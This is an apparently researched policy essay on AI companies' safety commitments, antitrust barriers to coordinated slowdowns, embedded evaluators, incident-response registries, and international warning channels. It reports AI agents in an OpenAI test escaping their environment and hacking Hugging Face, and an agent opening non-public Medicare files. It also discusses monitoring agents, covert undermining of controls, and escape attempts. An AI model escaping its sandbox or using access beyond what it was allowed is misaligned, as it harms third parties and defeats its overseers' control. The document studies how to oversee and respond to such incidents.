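Anthropic made the best-known unilateral promise of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. Anthropic later allowed itself to lower a required safeguard if another developer crossed the same capability threshold without that safeguard. Mengesha classifies this change as a relaxation of the commitment.

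Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without government help. It promised regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals instead.

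Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He warned that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. The original promise also seems to have had little purpose if it did not cover competition, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and a promise to pause matters only when a company would lose something by pausing.

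Still, Anthropic's reasoning has some support in theory. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits. But when the two are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both hold back. Under Anthropic's clause, restraint would end at that point, because neither firm has a lead.

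If every developer adopted the clause, it could bind at most one of them at a time, and it would bind none in a close race, which is usually the most dangerous kind. A promise to hold back for as long as rivals verifiably did the same could bind them all, but someone would have to check that they were complying.

### The calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the US government to act, so it bound nobody. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities, though not halt it. He noted that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

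Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This committed nobody to anything, and Amodei conceded that parts of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
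- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which no company can do for them.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, but these statements did not commit their companies to slowing down. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. An agreement on pace could fail if Meta alone declined to join.

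### What competition law forbids

Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, even if they trusted one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. For others, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Criminal fines can reach $100 million or more, managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and those harmed can sue for three times their losses.

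Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to slow AI development would differ in that it would hold back a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public. EU law also allows some restrictive agreements that improve products or promote progress, if consumers get a fair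 share of the benefit, but few companies would want to be the first to test that argument on AI.

The law still allows each company to slow down on its own. Companies can also legally work together to write technical standards that any developer may use, and to lobby for a law that slows them all. They can warn each other about a flaw with little legal risk, but sharing release dates carries much more.

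Congress has limited companies' antitrust liability before to let them cooperate. A 1984 law shields registered research ventures from triple damages, and a 2015 law protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's second step would need an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could agree to limit the rate of progress.

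Such a waiver could protect the companies that already lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help Anthropic and burden newcomers with rules only rich companies can afford. This is a good objection to costly rules for every company, but a weaker one to limiting how fast the largest developers can advance, which would give smaller ones time to catch up. A narrow waiver could cover talks on safety and the pace of development, keep the ban on discussing prices and customers, require officials to attend, and expire after a year or two.

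### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems
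- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. The four layers also do not limit any company's pace. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies develop AI models.

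Earlier commitments to the White House offer some evidence of what to expect. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on the voluntary promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over 50% overall and only 17% for securing model weights. Some companies may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders could not rely on it.

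### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out its first step fairly quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

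The publication terms matter as much as the access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. In the final arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

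OpenAI followed on 16 November with four shorter or narrower projects, which it listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
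| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

These are serious investigations by capable groups, but they fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives employees good reason not to report a manager's decision.

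Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. If Apollo had poor access, this right lets readers discount its report, but they still won't have the missing evidence.

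OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The programme probably complies, since the accord requires only an independent evaluator, not employee-level access.

Both companies chose their own evaluators, which raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. This would be about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue, but could be a large share of revenue for the unit that does the work. The magazine also says that METR, which takes no payment from developers, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder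 now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

In November, METR published an important finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding alarmed many safety researchers, so METR was evidently free to publish bad news of that kind. But rapid progress can also attract investors, so a report that Anthropic had broken a promise would be a harder test of METR's freedom.

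### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November Anthropic made its first specific promise about the pace of AI development. It promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January. It moved staff to security during the delay, and they fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

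The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants development to stop, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there will be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

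Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and which work counts as alignment or security research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The distinction can be unclear, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

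The claim about training is subject to one outside constraint. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If that disclosure were false, investors could bring legal claims against the company. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since paused general release of newer frontier models.

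### Testing the promises

A company's promise is more valuable if it is specific, outsiders can tell when it is broken, breaking it has consequences for the company, and it still applies when a rival does not join. As of early December 2026, the main promises compared as follows.

| Promise | Specific? | Visible breach? | Cost of a breach | Holds without every rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pause | Partly, since Anthropic judged the thresholds | Sometimes | Bad publicity | Meant to, but Anthropic dropped it |
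| Anthropic's version 3.0 | No, "significant lead" has no number | Hardly | Bad publicity | Only if Anthropic is well ahead |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Fairly | Yes, METR can speak out | Bad publicity | So far |
| OpenAI's four assessments | Yes, but narrower than the pledge | Yes, within each project | Bad publicity | So far |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | On length, less so on exemptions | Only if an evaluator checks | Bad publicity, perhaps legal claims | So far |
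| White House accord | No common test or auditor | Only in part | No penalty of its own | Yes on paper |

Letting evaluators in is easier to sustain than slowing down, because a company loses little of its lead by granting access. Continuing to pause while a rival catches up is much harder, and no company has yet done so under a binding promise.

Companies' commitments are weakest on penalties for breaking them. Some existing law could help, since the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies would file plans for specified emergencies, backed by bonds they would lose if they failed to act. Suppose a company would gain $400 million by breaking a promise. If outsiders have a 20% chance of catching the breach, the bond has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If embedded evaluators raise that chance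 to 80%, a bond of just over $500 million is enough, though someone would still have to enforce the penalty.

### How far to rely on voluntary action

The best argument for voluntary action is that companies can start at once and learn as they go. METR's team began work at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, while California took about a year to pass SB 53 and bring it into force. Evaluators are also discovering which conditions matter, such as private interviews with staff and the right to dispute redactions. Legislators could hardly have written good rules on these points before anyone had tried them.

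Voluntary safety practices can spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recollection, but other developers published safety policies after Anthropic's, and California later made such policies enforceable. Anthropic now proposes a law that would require developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

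The first objection to coordination among AI companies concerns their motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the company that is winning. Even sincere managers have to answer to investors. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

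Voluntary programmes can also give careless companies a good name. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. They found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies, and may have reduced it more slowly. At the time the programme had no outside checks or real penalties, much like the White House accord. If politicians treat the accord as a reason to put off legislation, the public could be worse off than with no accord.

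American nuclear companies did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every member's plants and shares its ratings with the members' chief executives. The companies knew that one more accident could shut them all down, and poor ratings could raise their insurance costs. But the institute pressed the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The managers made major changes only after the government regulator shut the plant in 1987, when it learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

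## Responding to incidents that cross companies and borders

Responders to an AI incident may not know whose system caused it, whereas a nuclear inspector knows whose plant is at fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. For more than a week, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know they were its own.

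### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR later counted about 700 of some 1,200 agents that took part. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack by itself. On 16 July it disclosed the intrusion, blamed an unidentified "autonomous AI agent" and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

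In its first notice, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data and credentials while it was still checking the effects on customers and partners. Dubach, a blogger who followed the changing public account, considers this the correct level of certainty for a first notice. That seems right, because a company that waits until it fully understands an attack leaves others exposed.

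OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. IFP found that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

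OpenAI could have recognized the problem sooner. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI also concedes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack as unsafe, so outsiders were better protected from agents run by OpenAI's customers than from those OpenAI ran itself.

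From 11 to 20 July, no one had both the knowledge and the power to stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only defend itself. Law enforcement could investigate but had no suspect. OpenAI could have shut the agents down but didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face's defences held well enough that this didn't matter much, but a hospital or a small business might not have defended itself as well.

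OpenAI has since promised tighter network controls for its research, more monitoring of its agents' reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. OpenAI (2026) also announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check what the models had done inside both companies' networks, while METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, assessed the models' behaviour.

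For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation's narrow scope was a more serious limit than the redactions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out most of the weeks when OpenAI was missing warnings, and the public account of those weeks comes from OpenAI.

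METR wants independent investigations to become normal after serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would determine which models and safeguards were involved and whether the agents had deceived people. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

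In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board has for decades investigated crashes independently of both the airline and the FAA, and it can compel testimony and documents. The board can't order changes, but it decides for itself how far back to trace a crash's causes.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

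| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | August |
| Warning to the victim | The victim had found the attack itself | 10 September |
| What the victim could still do by then | Contain the attack | Repair the weakness and assess the damage |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access. Depending on which day in August it found out, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by one to five weeks, but the government would still have waited at least 47 days. A reporting deadline would therefore have helped less than better monitoring.

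Data protection law does little to help in this case. Australia's privacy law makes the organisation that holds the records mainly responsible for reporting a breach, but it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. By September officials could repair the weakness, look for other intruders who had used it, and decide whether to warn anyone whose information was in the files, but these steps would have been much more useful in June.

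### Why nobody had a joint plan

Mengesha identifies a "coordination gap" in responding to AI failures. Developers' safety policies focus on prevention, such as testing a model and withholding it if its safeguards are too weak. They rely on everyone else knowing what to do if prevention fails. But companies and governments have no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another and no agreed route for escalating warnings, and they do not know how one another would react.

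Even very good prevention doesn't remove the need to respond to incidents. If a developer stops 99% of its agents' escape attempts, there is still about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds.

Plans that make sense separately can also conflict. Suppose a developer plans to let an escaped agent keep running under observation so that staff can find any copies it has made, while the cloud company hosting it plans to close the account immediately. If neither knows the other's plan, the cloud company may destroy the only trail to the copies. Two people could settle this in an afternoon beforehand, but they would struggle to do so during an attack, when they might be talking for the first time.

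Mengesha attributes the gap to companies spending too little on readiness because, like shared tests and security, it mostly benefits others. This explains less well why they haven't exchanged emergency contacts and outline plans, which would cost almost nothing. Secrecy and fear of liability probably explain that better, and subsidies would not remove either.

### The Scenario Response Registry

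Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with the harm it could cause.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. A plan specifies what would trigger action, what the filer would do and what resources it has set aside.
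3. The registry's staff compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and suggest changes.
4. Exercises and real incidents show which scenarios and plans were wrong, and the panel revises the library.

The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential. Filers would date their plans and use a standard form, so that they could not later claim to have promised something else.

If every developer had filed a plan to search its own records within 24 hours of any report of an attack by an unidentified AI agent, Hugging Face's notice of 16 July would have triggered a search, and OpenAI might have found its agents on the 17th instead of the 20th. The same plan would not have triggered a search in the Medicare case, because nobody had reported anything. Registries help when somebody has noticed a problem but doesn't know who can fix it.

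Mengesha would offer companies that file good plans lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies with weak plans would face more audits. Mengesha also proposes a forfeitable bond, which has a flaw if companies write their own triggers. Suppose a developer posts $500 million and expects to fail to act in time one time in four when its trigger is met. If it expects to meet a sensitive trigger once in five years, it loses an average of $25 million a year. If it expects to meet a less sensitive one once in 50 years, it loses $2.5 million a year. The developer therefore has good reason to file the less sensitive trigger, unless the panel sets the triggers or the rewards for a sensitive one are worth more than $22.5 million a year.

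Lighter regulation is also a risky reward because it would let a company do less prevention in exchange for a promise about how it would respond. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file detailed plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. The other weaknesses Mengesha lists are scenarios that miss the real danger, false confidence in filed plans, and capture of the panel by industry or by officials who want more power. Unannounced drills would expose some of the empty plans, since a developer that takes four days to answer a drill is unlikely to answer a real warning within a day.

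Mengesha argues for starting a modest registry soon rather than waiting for a perfect one. It would need only scenarios, regular exercises, participants willing to file plans and a body to review those plans. One country or a group of companies could start it, as long as their procedures were compatible with those of others. The argument is convincing for exchanging contacts and plans, but less so for the bonds and regulatory rewards, which could do harm if the people judging the plans were not yet competent.

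### How other fields pass on warnings

Other dangerous fields have had to solve parts of this problem. Mengesha points to three devices, each of which supplies something that AI lacks.

| | International Health Regulations | Nuclear event scale | US infrastructure sector bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Early warning between countries | A common measure of severity | Regular contact between companies and an agency |
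| Who first judges an event | The country where it happens | The country where it happens | Usually the company |
| Time to report | 24 hours after assessment | 24 hours for level 2 and above, by request | Varies, for example 24 hours for pipelines |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | Depends on the sector |

The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The country must do this even if it doesn't know the cause. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and ask the country to confirm them.

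Countries agreed on the current version of the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had taken about three months to report the first cases of SARS. The new rules did not end late notification. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation the next day, and China replied on 3 January, although the rules give countries 24 hours to respond. The WHO can also be slow. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August.

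Countries can also suffer for reporting outbreaks. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had barred travellers from southern Africa. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country $2 billion, while hiding it costs $5 billion if others find out, which has a 30% chance of happening. Hiding it then costs $1.5 billion on average, which is less than reporting it. If other governments cut the cost of reporting to $1 billion, reporting becomes the cheaper choice. A developer that reports an intrusion by its own agents faces the same calculation, with lawsuits and lost customers in place of travel bans. Protection for prompt reports could therefore encourage reporting as much as a penalty for late ones, though it should not cover the harm itself.

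The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Regulators in different countries can understand a rating without a long explanation. They can also rate near misses by how many layers of protection failed. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No radiation escaped, but the event still rated a 3.

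An AI scale could borrow this idea and rate an escape by how many safeguards the agents had got past, even if they did no damage. This would be difficult because AI developers have no agreed list of safeguards for a general-purpose model, whereas engineers know which barriers stand between a reactor's fuel and the public. Ratings can also lag behind events, so the nuclear scale is better for explaining an accident than for deciding what to do in its first days. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 a 4, then a 5, and did not raise it to a 7 until 12 April, after most of the radiation had escaped.

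A separate convention obliges countries to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. They adopted it in 1986, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Countries can still withhold this information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. In 2019, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel plant, but Russia denied responsibility. Other countries at least knew that something had happened because they could measure the radiation, whereas AI agents that copy a file leave nothing for a neighbouring country to measure.

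Within the United States, the government assigns an agency to each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy or finance, and the agency meets regularly with the companies in it, so the people involved know one another before an emergency. But when criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company in May 2021 and the company shut down a major fuel pipeline, it didn't contact the government's main cybersecurity agency, which learned of the attack from the FBI. The government then ordered pipeline operators to report attacks within 12 hours, and later extended the deadline to 24 hours.

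No single sector's agency is well suited to overseeing AI. A hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same model, so three agencies could receive reports of the same fault and treat them as unrelated problems. A testing institute could connect those reports if the agencies had to share them with it.

### Preparing agreements before a crisis

Such arrangements between countries usually take years to build. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments should prepare now, before a crisis makes them willing to act, because crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than produce new ones. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. Countries could agree relatively quickly once the politics changed because an American-led draft had been ready for years.

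A draft AI agreement would set out the main obligations and wording in advance, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments could work on the draft without promising to sign it. Chatham House would leave disputes over enforcement, cost-sharing and national sovereignty for later, which makes drafting easier but leaves the disputes that take longest to settle until a crisis. The Kigali negotiators were also amending a treaty that had worked for decades, an advantage AI negotiators lack.

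Governments can make some preparations without foreign agreement. Chatham House wants them to give themselves emergency powers that take effect under specified conditions. They could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system for a limited time, and call on other countries for help, subject to court review. Such powers would have given American officials a clearer basis for their June order on Mythos and Fable than a private letter under export law. But someone would still have to report that the conditions were met, and the only company able to connect the July attack to its source did not do so until July 20.

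Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, organised through the international network of testing institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers, but they are small. If the British institute sent ten people to help Australia for a month, it would be lending about a tenth of its staff, and it might need them most when the same model was causing trouble in Britain. Joint exercises would show how many people each country could spare, and they cost far less than a standing team.

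### The US–China incident channel

Rivals also need a way to warn each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, a CBS News report from that month, accurately describes the channel as something the presidents agreed to set up. Washington calls the regular talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's statement called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

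A working channel needs people on duty at both ends, a shared idea of what counts as an incident, and leaders who let their officials answer. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 had operators around the clock, who sent test messages every hour. But equipment isn't enough if leaders refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs. An agreement between presidents in September is therefore weak evidence that officials would answer during a real dispute.

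A channel between governments cannot be faster or more reliable than the information developers give those governments. Suppose AI agents being tested by an American developer broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might ask over the channel whether it was deliberate. If the developer knew as little as OpenAI did between 11 and 20 July, American officials could honestly reply that they knew of no such operation and be wrong about the attack's source. China would then have less reason to believe the next denial.

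Even if the message is true, the other side might not believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The claim becomes more credible if the sender shuts down the agents and hands over records that would be hard to fake. Officials would have to decide beforehand which records they could share without revealing how the model works.

### The Paris call

The most recent promise about warnings, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has many more parties. It came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four civil society groups and ten companies also signed, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka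 risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026).

Japan took part in the meeting but is not on the list of signatories released by the Canadian prime minister's office, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists it among the declaration's first backers. The US Treasury secretary attended, but his government did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Macron nonetheless claimed "commitments from everyone" in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

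The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious events, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to the French presidency's communiqué, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also agreed to build ways to shut their systems down and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

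If governments keep that last promise, it could matter more than the warnings. Australia would know what it could claim from a foreign developer, and the developer would have a financial reason to watch its agents more closely.

The Paris call is not binding, and the communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Experience with the health regulations suggests he is partly right, because even a legal duty with a 24-hour deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt warning, and the call is much weaker than such a duty.

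It could still help companies that want to warn each other but don't know how. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed, so they could agree on contacts and a response time without waiting for the study. Australia was not among the first signatories, and it is unclear whether the companies' promise extends to governments that haven't joined. Without a deadline, OpenAI could also argue that telling Australia after 84 days would have kept the promise.

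## Coordination among governments without a treaty

Without agreeing to limit anyone's AI development, governments can share not only warnings but also scientific assessments, test methods, test results and technical standards, and can accept each other's audits. Two countries can start doing this on their own. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing their best practice on testing and their knowledge of what advanced systems can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. A day later Norway announced a fast-working expert group on how AI affects the country's basic security interests, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). Norway has no leading AI developer, so it depends on information from abroad, but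 it also needs people at home who can judge what that information means for its hospitals or power grid.

### What governments can share

| Shared | What a country needs to take part | What a country without developers or an institute gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments | A few researchers to nominate, and officials who can use the findings | An account of the risks that it could not have compiled alone |
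| Test methods | Engineers and computing time, or at least people who can write and mark questions in local languages | Tests that work in its own languages |
| Test results | Secure handling and, often, the developer's permission | Warning about models it could never have tested |
| Technical standards | Experts who can attend committee meetings for years | Requirements it can copy into its own laws and contracts |
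| Recognition of audits | A way to check that foreign auditors are competent | Assurance about foreign products without paying for another audit |

Test results are probably the hardest of these to share, because an institute's access agreement with a developer may forbid sharing details. Even a close ally can't count on access to models, since the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new ones from Britain's institute.

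Methods are easier to share, but publishing a test's questions can spoil it, because they may end up in the training data of later models. The signatories of November's Paris call agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools. They would do better to publish the procedures and keep many of the questions private. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gives the full text and lists nine signatory countries, the six named in earlier reports plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

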